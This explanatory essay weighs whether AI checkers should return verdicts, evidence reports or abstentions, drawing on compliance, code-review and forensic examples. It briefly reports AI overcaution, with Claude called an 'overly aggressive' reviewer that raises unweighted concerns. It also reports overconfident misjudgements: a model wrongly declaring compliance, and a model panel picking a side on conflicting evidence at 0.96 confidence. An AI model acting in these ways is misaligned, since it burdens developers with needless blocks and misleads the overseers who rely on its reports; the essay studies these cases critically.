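# Should AI systems refuse to issue verdicts when acting as checkers?

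## What a checker does and what it can report

An AI checker is an AI model that people ask to judge whether a piece of work, a claim or a case meets a standard. Software teams use checkers to review code changes, editors can use them to look for invented citations, and companies use them to compare their records with the law. A checker can return a verdict, meaning an overall conclusion such as pass or fail. It can also report only the evidence it found, or decline to conclude anything. People disagree about which of these it should do.

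A compliance officer might use a model to check 1,000 company files against a single data-protection rule. Under this rule, an organisation that hands personal data to outside contractors must let the people concerned look up those contractors at any time. South Korea has such a rule, and *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a case under it. An agency sent 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not disclose the arrangement on its website until 20 October 2021. A language model that read the case concluded that the agency had complied, because the disclosure was public and easy to verify. It missed the sixteen months before the disclosure, which put the agency in breach.

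Put that agency's file among the 1,000 and suppose that this time the checker notices the gap. It could report the finding to the officer in any of these forms:

| Form | What the officer receives |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Fail. |
| Hedged verdict | Fail, with 80% confidence. |
| Evidence report | The agency sent images to 24 contractors in June 2020. Its website listed them from 20 October 2021. The file records no earlier notice. |
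| Abstention | No verdict. The file does not show whether the agency gave notice by some other route before October 2021. |

A checker can also hedge in words ("probably fails"), and it can attach evidence to a verdict. When it abstains, the case normally goes to a person or a stronger model, which is called escalation.

The officer who receives an abstention needs to know why, because a letter to the company may settle the matter if evidence is missing, but more evidence may not help if the existing evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) illustrates the difference with the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence on file refuted the claim for healthy people but qualified this for lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although a label for conflicting evidence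 was available and fitted. The panel took a side in the same way on 28 of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, though nobody has independently confirmed how reliable those labels are.

A pass can hide missing evidence too. The system that Kim and colleagues built marks each condition of a rule as supported, contradicted or absent from the record. Because the burden of proof lies with whoever alleges a violation, the system does not count an absent fact as a breach. One company may therefore pass because its documents prove compliance and another because its file lacks the relevant facts, and a bare "pass" looks the same for both. With a list of the absent facts, the officer would know which files to ask about.

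Leaving out the verdict doesn't make an output neutral either. In the Korean case, the model gave as its reason that the agency had published the list on 20 October 2021, which is true. An evidence report containing only that sentence would have led the officer to the same wrong conclusion, because the relevant date was the one in June 2020.

### What an output triggers

Verdicts with the same wording can differ in force. An advisory verdict informs whoever decides, while a binding verdict takes effect unless someone intervenes. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an announcement by the code-hosting company GitHub, describes a product that offers both. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and every review by GitHub's Copilot model now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not count towards the approvals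 that a project requires before anyone can merge the change. Administrators can turn on a setting that makes Copilot's approval count, and they can limit it to chosen parts of the code. In a project that requires only one approval, Copilot's may then be enough, though its assessment could be the same with the setting off.

The opposite mismatch occurs when an output presented only as information effectively decides the case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and sends the figure to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. It replied that it only supplied information and that its partners made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under EU data-protection law,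 because lenders drew so strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all consumer loan applications when the score was too low. The judges added that treating the score as mere preparation would open a way around the law's safeguards.

A credit score is closer to a hedged verdict than to an evidence report, and the ruling does not settle how the law would treat an evidence report. In practice, though, if the compliance officer fines every company whose evidence report mentions a late notice, the report determines the outcome even if it isn't labelled a verdict.

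### Fixed targets and judgement calls

Some questions about a file have a fixed answer, such as whether the signature is present or the contractor list is dated. Others require weighing several considerations, such as whether a safeguard is adequate for the data it protects. Frederickson (2026), in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, a conference abstract on the pooling of medical research, calls the first kind of task verification and the second judgement. Verification means comparing an output with a target already specified, such as checking whether a study meets an eligibility criterion. Judgement means choosing the target, or choosing which kind of error to risk. Whether to admit a borderline study to a review, for instance, depends on what the review is for and whether its users would rather miss a relevant study or include an irrelevant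 one. Reading the study more carefully cannot settle that, and on Frederickson's account, adding a human reviewer does not resolve such cases until someone makes the decision rule and the tradeoff explicit.

That is a conceptual argument, but two comparisons of AI and human reviewers show a similar split. In *AI-Assisted Risk of Bias Assessment in Observational Studies*, Agai and Robinson (2026) gave a model the same passages that experienced reviewers had used to rate 128 studies, so any difference had to come from the assessment rather than the search for evidence. The model agreed with the reviewers 95.1% to 100% of the time on questions that depend on explicit reporting, and 76.3% to 89% on questions that need contextual judgement. In *Strong on the Objective, Divergent on the Subjective*, Musthafa KK, Priyadarshini and colleagues (2026) found agreement of 92% to 100% on the more objective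 items and 64% to 88% on the more subjective ones across 25 lung-cancer trials. Agreement with people is not quite the same as being right, and where experts would differ among themselves, a low figure may mean that the question has several defensible answers.

A more specific rule can also turn part of a judgement call into a question of fact. A duty to notify people of a data breach "without delay" may well require judgement about how many days are too many. But in a Korean case that Kim and colleagues describe, the difficulty was deciding when the duty began. The people affected were notified shortly after the investigation results came in, but the duty had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. Once the rule fixes the starting point, a checker can verify the dates. Most real standards mix questions of fact and judgement, so "fail" alone does not show whether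 the verdict rests on a missing date or on an opinion about adequacy.

### How far to trust a pass and a fail

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 files break the rule and 950 are sound. The checker gives a verdict on all of them, with these results:

| | Breaks the rule | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's verdict: fail | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Checker's verdict: pass | 5 | 912 | 917 |

The checker fails 83 files, of which 45 (54%) contain a real breach. The other 38 are false fails, sound files that the checker rejected. It passes 917 files, of which only 5 (about 0.5%) contain a breach, and these are false passes. A pass from this checker is therefore much more reliable than a fail. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. The checker is right on 957 of the 1,000 files, or 95.7%, but a clerk who passed every file unread would be right on 950.

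The "fail" is weak because sound files are so common. The checker wrongly fails just 4% of them, yet 4% of 950 is nearly as many files as 90% of 50. In general, if *p* is the share of files that break the rule, *d* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of sound files that it wrongly fails, then

chance that a "fail" is right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 5%, *d* at 90% and *f* at 4%, this gives the 54% above. The same checker's "fail" is right 31% of the time if 2% of files break the rule, and 91% of the time if 30% do.

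People often get this calculation wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) recounts the standard example of a breast-cancer screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once actually have it. Physicians often answer 80%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and a compliance officer who hears that a checker "catches 90% of violations" can easily make it.

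For some real checkers the figures are worse than in the invented example. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that look for false citations, estimates that when 2% of citations are false, only 4% of the flags from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, are correct. Kim and colleagues tested a small model on 406 decisions by South Korea's data-protection regulator. When they simply asked it for violations, it caught 87.5% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right, was only 29.4 out of 100, which implies that roughly 18% of its flags were right. With their own method, the same model caught 80% of violations, and about 42% of its flags were right.

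A "pass" is not always the safer verdict to believe. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested AI validators on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The validators recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid. A checker with roughly those rates would catch 12 of the officer's 50 bad files and miss 38. About 4% of its passes would then be wrong, compared with 5% if the officer picked files at random, so a "pass" would carry almost no information. Working out how reliable a verdict is requires both error rates and an estimate of how common violations are.

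### Confidence, coverage and reliance

A hedged verdict is meant to put this information in the output itself. A checker is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the files it fails with 80% confidence, 80% should break the rule. The checker in the example catches 90% of violations, but it would be badly calibrated if it therefore attached 90% confidence to each "fail", because its confidence should average 54%. The section "Whether AI checkers know when they are wrong" covers measurements of how well calibrated actual models are.

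A checker that can abstain needs two further measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines both for a system that checks scientific claims. One function picks the answer, and a separate function *g* equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g*, and selective risk is the average loss on the cases where *g* is 1, which equals the error rate if every error counts the same.

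In the officer's case the checker has 100% coverage and a selective risk of 4.3%, or 43 errors in 1,000. If it kept its passes but escalated the 83 files it would have failed, coverage would drop to 91.7% and selective risk to about 0.5%, and the officer would have 83 files to read. More often a designer sets a confidence threshold below which the checker abstains, and where to set it depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, 2026) tested such a policy on 272 items of data that a model had extracted from medical studies. The policy accepted 116 of them without human review, a coverage of 42.6%, and 95.7% of these were correct, which leaves five errors. It escalated 154 and rejected two. The reported overall accuracy of 98.2% assumes that people corrected every error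 in those 156 items.

Whether people do so depends on how they treat the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collects definitions in which over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The officer over-relies by closing the five bad files that the checker passed, and under-relies by tiring of false alarms and dismissing some of the 45 real breaches. Good results alone do not show that the officer is telling right advice from wrong, because someone who accepted every verdict unread would still be correct on 957 files. To separate reliance from independent agreement, von Felten and colleagues recorded what people thought before they saw the advice, and then whether they changed their minds.

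Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, describes it as a "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. The article singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so the danger it describes exists even where a person formally makes the final decision.

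There are three main positions on what a checker should report. The first is that it should give a verdict on every case, because someone has to decide anyway and a clear answer is easy to act on and to score. The second is that it should give an evidence report, with findings, quotations and sources, and leave pass or fail to a person. The third is that it should be selective, giving a verdict when it is confident enough and escalating the rest.

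## The case for giving a verdict

Supporters of verdicts argue that someone has to turn a checker's findings into a yes or no, since a pull request is either merged or not, and a compliance officer either closes a file or opens a case. If the checker reports only its findings, that decision passes to a person who usually has less time and has read less of the material.

Suppose the officer has 40 hours for the 1,000 files. If every file comes with an evidence report but no verdict, the officer has 2.4 minutes to read each report and decide. With the verdicts in the earlier example, the officer can close the 917 passes unread and spend nearly half an hour on each of the 83 fails, which should be enough to clear most of the 38 false ones. The officer would miss the five breaches among the passes. Evidence reports alone would catch more breaches only if the officer missed fewer than five of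 the 50 while deciding a case every 2.4 minutes. This assumes a checker that catches 90% of breaches. If it caught only a quarter of them, the officer would probably do better to read everything quickly.

Software companies face a similar problem because AI models now write code faster than people can read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical change a person submitted at Meta contained about twice as much code as a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes, which implies roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours also fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the main code repository at the AI company Anthropic took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than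 30,000 a day in September.

Many human reviews also have little visible effect. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people had approved over half of the web-hosting company's pull requests without comment, and that 18% got a rubber stamp in under five minutes. Its engineers distinguish alignment, agreeing on what to build and how, from verification, confirming that the result works. They argue that most changes to a mature program need only verification, and that AI does this well. A reviewer may read a sound change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't prove that the reviews were empty.

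Faster approval may not solve the problem everywhere, though. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) summarises a study of 718 firms in which reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request after coding agents arrived. This suggests that poor drafts are a problem as well as slow reviewers.

### Keeping score

Supporters of verdicts count it as an advantage that a verdict can turn out to be wrong. If a checker passes a change that then breaks the product, the team can record a false pass, and after enough cases it knows roughly how far to trust the checker. A list of concerns is harder to score, because a warning such as "This function might fail under heavy load" is defensible whether or not the function ever fails. In the Korean privacy case, the model's stated reason was true, and its error was visible only because it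 then concluded that the agency had complied.

A list of concerns also doesn't show how much each one matters. Edward Yang, who works on PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, wrote on PyTorch's developer blog in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was "overly aggressive" as a code reviewer. Yang gave Claude criteria for when a concern should hold up a change. The problem may have been in the program already, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the feared situation can arise, or the stakes may be too low to justify an elaborate repair. Someone has to settle these points before deciding on the change, and a developer who receives six unweighted comments has to do so for each one.

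A checker can give a verdict and also show its evidence. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a system in which AI reviewers return findings, each with a severity and a confidence score, and an ordinary program with fixed rules turns the findings into a verdict. Developers can inspect the findings, and the company has a yes or no to compare with what happens later.

### How code review moved towards verdicts in 2026

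Around March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an AI reviewer that commented on pull requests but did not approve them, because approval was "still a human call". At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. By 24 November the company had a product in beta, Claude Ship, that can approve pull requests. KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship* describes it as a set of tools that review a pull request, fix problems and, if the team allows it, approve it under a policy file.

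GitHub had taken the same step in September, with the setting that makes Copilot's approval count. It is off by default, and administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. If they limit it by file path, Copilot could approve changes to the documentation but not to the payment code. Like a human reviewer's approval, Copilot's lapses if the author adds code afterwards. GitHub published no figures with the announcement on how often Copilot's assessments are right.

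Anthropic has given a fuller account of its own practice. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and a change to that tool goes through these steps, as Wang describes them:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh context, without the first agent's working history.
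2. Once the pull request is open, automated tests run across the different platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents hunt for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and those that survive the vote go to the author in order of severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier judges how risky the change is and sets how many people must approve it: none, one or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
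6. The checks run again on the latest version of the program. Anthropic's employees use the change first, and the company then releases it in stages, ready to switch it off or roll it back.

A "fail" from the AI reviewers therefore stands until someone resolves the finding, while a "pass" is enough without a person's agreement only in the lowest risk tier. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a commentary on the process by the developer paddo (2026), lists billing and the automatic updater among the parts that always need a person, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team also capped the rounds at three, after which the author has to rethink the change.

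The team also puts the argument about scoring into practice by turning every past incident into a test case for the reviewer and keeping a new prompt, tool or model only if it raises the score on those cases. Its stated goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no rise in incidents or reverts (changes taken out after the merge). Wang reasons that saving time on reading doesn't help if people then spend that time on repairs.

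From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That share matters for judging a single approval, but the amount of repair work depends on the total number of reverts. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), works on a larger scale. Meta calls a proposed change a "diff". Many diffs there now come from AI agents that follow a runbook, a prepared set of instructions for one kind of task. Fixed rules first exclude open-source code and code that falls under US financial-reporting law. They also exclude any runbook that caused a production incident in the previous 60 days or whose diffs people often rejected or reverted. A statistical model then scores how likely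 each diff is to do damage. By default, only the safest 20% of diffs proceed, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong record.

A language model reads the code only after that. It can accept the change if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and if it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. If there is any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. An accepted change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then goes into the product. The default is stricter for code that people write, and only the safest 5% qualifies. The author may then release the change at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. That later review can also be waived, depending on further criteria.

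By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Their median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which cannot be right as written because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

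In a May 2026 playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR. The aim was to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging, and only for maintainers who could already approve changes to the files involved. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system, now called GreenLight, approves maintainers' pull requests. The AI verdict replaces a colleague's review of work by someone the project already trusts, while changes from outside contributors still need human approval.

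### Checkers that outperform experts

If a checker is right more often than the person it advises, leaving the decision to that person can add errors, and will do so unless the person can tell which of the checker's verdicts are wrong. The section "What people do with a verdict and with evidence alone" compares AI and human fact-checkers. A recent experiment on academic peer review has given supporters of verdicts some of their most striking evidence.

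*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well to help authors improve drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search, which it used about twelve times per review.

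A model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared the AI and human reviews. It first listed the topics relevant to each paper using only the paper itself, so that neither review could influence the criteria. AI judges may prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and asked former journal editors to judge a sample of pairs. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers'.

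However, the experiment tested the text of the reviews, not decisions to accept or reject papers. The service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard. Such a review is closer to an evidence report than to a verdict, and an editor could prefer the AI's version every time and still make the decision personally. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers. The result weakens one reason for withholding verdicts, which is that a checker notices less than an expert would, but the experiment did not test whether the AI weighs what it notices as well as an editor does.

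Earlier comparisons were also less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews came from AI.

### What lies behind the companies' figures

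The figures from Anthropic and Meta are the best evidence that binding verdicts work in daily use, but neither set isolates the effect of the AI reviewer. The fall in the Claude Code team's revert rate between June and September could be due to better models for reviewing code, better models for writing it, or a shift towards small changes that rarely break anything.

RADAR's figures have a different weakness. It was built to select safe changes, so the changes it selects should cause fewer incidents even if the language model at the end contributes nothing. In an example from Adams and colleagues, using the risk score alone to flag the riskiest 10% of changes might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, before any review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. A firmer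 test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers instead, then compare the outcomes of the two halves.

Smaller companies report clean records that are weaker evidence than they seem. Bates writes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the messaging company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI approvals, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. But if the true rate were one incident per 200 approvals, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 500. A record of none in 500 is good evidence only against rates above roughly 0.6%.

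Counts of reverts and incidents also capture only the harm that somebody notices. Adams and colleagues point out that developers may repair a fault without recording an incident, and that they revert some changes merely as a precaution. A security hole that nobody has yet exploited looks the same in the records as sound code. False fails can also go unnoticed, because a blocked change never runs, so nobody may learn that it was fine.

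This weakens the claim that verdicts are easy to score. If the compliance officer audited 100 of the 917 passes at random, there would be a better than even chance of finding none of the five breaches. Scoring passes properly takes large samples or planted faults. It is still easier than scoring a list of concerns, because nobody has defined what counts as a miss for a list.

### An author and a reviewer with the same blind spots

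When Claude writes the code, looks for the bugs and votes on the findings, the votes may not be independent. If one copy of the model overlooks a kind of mistake, the others may too. In paddo's tests, a version of Claude failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while a Google model passed them every time. An OpenAI model dropped the same instruction in all four runs.

The developer then searched five weeks of logs for changes that a model from another company had reviewed after Claude. Of the 51 such reviews, 29 found at least one serious bug. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

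As paddo says, these numbers are rough. The 51 reviews covered only about ten changes with serious bugs, one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the code changed between the first review and the second. Claude itself decided which findings were real. We also have no matching figure for a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs just by looking again. The section "Whether AI checkers know when they are wrong" covers more systematic measurements of how much models' errors overlap.

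Withholding the verdict would not fix a shared blind spot, because a model that overlooks a bug will also leave it out of an evidence report. To find the bug, the person receiving the report would have to read the code, and companies turned to AI reviewers because people lacked the time to do that. The better remedy is to use a reviewing model from another developer, along with tests that don't depend on any model's opinion, and both are compatible with giving a verdict.

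### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Anthropic and Meta can let an AI approval take effect partly because they can undo the change. Wang describes investing heavily in making mistakes quick and easy to undo, and RADAR's waiting period lets people step in before a change goes live. A binding verdict needs a stronger justification when a change can't be undone.

The condition can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *h* be the cost of a human review, *x* the number of extra errors per case if the checker decides instead of a person, and *L* the average loss from an error, including any harm done before someone corrects it. A binding verdict is the cheaper choice when

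*xL* < *h*.

Suppose a review costs £30 and the checker makes one extra error in every 200 cases. Making its verdict final then saves money as long as the average error costs less than £6,000. A faulty page layout that a developer rolls back within the hour costs much less than that, while a missed cancer costs far more.

Supporters of verdicts can reply that if the checker makes fewer errors than people do, *x* is negative and the verdict should bind however large *L* is. That is correct if only average harm matters. But someone has to know that *x* is negative, and irreversible errors often surface late. A missed tumour, for example, may take years to show. A software team can learn its checker's error rate within weeks and roll back the mistakes it finds. A hospital that learned the same way would harm patients, so it needs evidence from cases with known outcomes before it lets a verdict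 bind.

Who bears the loss also matters. A company that lets an AI approve its code pays for many of the resulting failures itself, so it has a strong reason to tighten the rule. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the applicant bears the loss, and a successful appeal six months later will not restore a home lost in the meantime.

Some software mistakes are irreversible too. Rolling back the faulty file path that paddo found would close the hole, but it would not restore the privacy of files a stranger had already read. Extra human approval also makes sense for billing code, because reverting a change does not bring back money that has left the account. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a more modest role for AI at Meta outside code review. In the company's privacy and safety reviews, AI finds the relevant legal requirements, fills in documents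 and points out possible problems to support expert decisions. Protti does not give reversibility as the reason, but a product that has exposed people's data is much harder to put right than a faulty line of code.

The compliance officer is more likely to learn of a wrong "fail" than a wrong "pass". A company that the checker wrongly fails will usually object, and the officer can then reopen the file, but a company that the checker wrongly passes has no reason to complain, and the people whose data the company mishandled may never find out. A binding "pass" is therefore riskier to leave unexamined than a binding "fail", even though in the example a "pass" is right far more often.

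## The case for reporting evidence and leaving the decision to a person

How much worse it is to close a bad file than to pursue a sound one depends on the consequences. People who favour evidence reports think the person who has to answer for those consequences should also set the threshold between pass and fail.

### A verdict contains a threshold

A checker that returns "fail" has estimated how likely it is that the file breaks the rule, and has also treated that likelihood as high enough to act on. The second step depends on costs. If *p* is the chance of a breach, *M* the cost of missing a real one and *W* the cost of acting against a sound file, then acting is cheaper on average when

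*p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*).

Suppose the agency's compliance officer and an official at the regulator both read the evidence report on the facial images. They see sixteen months with no recorded notice, but the agency may have given notice some other way, so each thinks a breach is 60% likely.

The agency's officer has to decide whether to have a lawyer look into the missing sixteen months. An unnecessary investigation costs £1,000 and overlooking a real breach costs £49,000, so the officer should investigate if the chance of a breach is above 2%. The official has to decide whether to impose a fine, and considers fining an innocent agency three times as bad as letting a guilty one off, so the official should fine only if the chance is above 75%. Although they agree on every fact, the officer should call the lawyer and the official should hold off and ask for more documents. A checker that returned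 "fail" whenever a breach was more likely than not would mislead the official here. On a file with a 10% chance of a breach, it would return "pass" and mislead the officer.

This shows who should set the threshold, but that person does not have to decide every case. Meta's engineers set RADAR's limits in advance, and the system applied them to each change. The officer could likewise tell a checker to fail any file above 2%. A hedged verdict of "60%" would also serve both readers if the checker is well calibrated.

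The argument therefore counts against verdicts whose threshold is hidden or belongs to someone else. It also applies when nobody can state the threshold beforehand, which is common with judgement calls. An officer may not know how weak a safeguard must be to count as inadequate until they see a borderline one. Almost any threshold gives the same answer to a question such as whether a signature is present, because the chance of a breach is usually close to 0 or 1.

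### Forensic scientists and auditors

Forensic science has a method for separating evidence from conclusions. The European network of forensic institutes has recommended since 2015 that scientists report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. The court supplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before this piece of evidence, and multiplies:

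odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Say a burglar broke a window and the police found matching glass on a suspect's jacket. The scientist estimates that such fragments would turn up 60% of the time if the suspect broke the window and 0.6% of the time if not, a ratio of 100. If, apart from the glass, the suspect is no more likely to have done it than any of 1,000 other people, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The glass raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If a witness and a phone record had already raised the odds to 1 to 4, the same glass would raise them to 25 to 1, or 96%. The scientist has not assessed the witness or the phone record and so has no basis for choosing between 9% and 96%.

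A checker's output can take the same form. In the officer's 1,000 files, the checker fails 90% of the bad ones and 4% of the sound ones, so its "fail" has a likelihood ratio of 22.5. The prior odds that a file is bad are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, which is the 54% worked out earlier. If the officer moves to an industry where breaches are more common, only the prior odds need to change, as long as the checker's two rates stay the same.

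Getting a trustworthy ratio is harder. A laboratory can consult surveys of how common a type of glass or a DNA profile is, but a language model that calls a late notice "strong evidence" of a breach has no comparable data to support the phrase. Someone would have to measure how often the model reports a late notice in files with a breach and in files without one. The ratio also depends on the alternative explanation. Glass found on a suspect is much weaker evidence if the suspect repairs windows for a living. Forensic practice also varies, and many fingerprint examiners still report that a print came from a particular person.

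Financial auditors work the other way round. They examine a company's accounts and must publish an opinion on them, because investors cannot inspect the ledgers and want a conclusion that they can compare across companies. If all is well, the auditor gives an unmodified opinion. Otherwise, international standards prescribe the form. An error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and pervasive if it affects the accounts as a whole:

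| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who issues a disclaimer formally declines to give an opinion and has to explain what evidence was missing. An auditor who has the evidence cannot issue one just because the conclusion is awkward.

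Courts and investors need different things because a court hears the rest of the evidence and has the time and authority to weigh it, while an investor has only the published accounts. The compliance officer, who holds the files, is more like the court. A customer who buys software after an AI security review is more like the investor and would get little use from a list of raw findings. Auditors sign their opinions and can face sanctions for bad ones, but an AI checker cannot, so a person or company still has to take responsibility for any opinion it gives.

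### Evidence for and against each possibility

In research on decision-making, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes going further than withholding the conclusion. The paper contrasts two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described the pair at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

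Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". For example, when a patient could have any of several diseases, the tool may narrow them to the most likely few, and the doctor picks one to examine. The tool then shows which symptoms and test results support that diagnosis and which count against it. If the case looks weak, the doctor moves to the next. A conventional system instead recommends one diagnosis and explains only why it is right and the others are wrong. Miller worries that people fixate on a recommendation once they see it, looking for reasons to accept it and no longer considering alternatives.

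Researchers have built working versions. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows the evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses. It assesses each feature of an image using weight of evidence, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is roughly how the forensic scientist assesses the glass.

Miller recommends the approach only for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. A regulator deciding on one large fine meets these conditions, but an officer with 2.4 minutes per file has far too little time.

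The most favourable test so far is *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), in which 302 people judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's recommendation with an explanation, a second saw evidence for and against each price range but no recommendation, and a third saw an explanation without being told which answer it explained. Each person judged 12 houses, chosen so that the model was wrong on half. People who saw a recommendation followed it 74% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw evidence for and against each range chose the model's wrong answer 53% of the time, and their estimates were slightly more accurate overall and took no longer to make.

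People who saw only evidence also departed from the model more often when it was right, in 24% of cases against 18% for people who saw its recommendation. This did little harm in the experiment because the model was wrong half the time, but it would do more with a better model. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time and the same rates apply. In 1,000 cases, people who saw only evidence would repeat about 21 fewer of its 100 errors but reject about 60 more of its 900 correct answers. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one, leaving out the recommendation would reduce errors only if the checker was right less than about 76% of the time. That figure is rough, because people might rely on a better checker differently.

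The third group did worst at using good advice, going against the model in 41% of the cases where the model was right. People who couldn't tell which conclusion the evidence related to tended to ignore it. An evidence report that lists findings without linking each one to a condition of the rule may have the same problem.

Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. In a smaller group of participants who explained their choices, everyone shown this evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

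*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from Miller's design. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them such as age, education and number of children. Participants received £3 for taking part and could earn up to £6 more for accuracy. The score was the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. People who saw only the AI's probability averaged 0.173, and people with no help averaged 0.200. The group whose tool followed Miller's design most closely, with buttons to open the evidence on each side, averaged 0.230. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the design made people's estimates worse.

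Only 63% of the group with buttons opened the evidence on both sides for all four strangers. When asked afterwards how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 facts about the strangers on average, compared with 3.1 among people who had worked alone. The evidence seems to have replaced some of their own reading. They also took about ten seconds longer per case than people who saw only a probability. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation, although Kornowicz's participants did not report significantly more effort.

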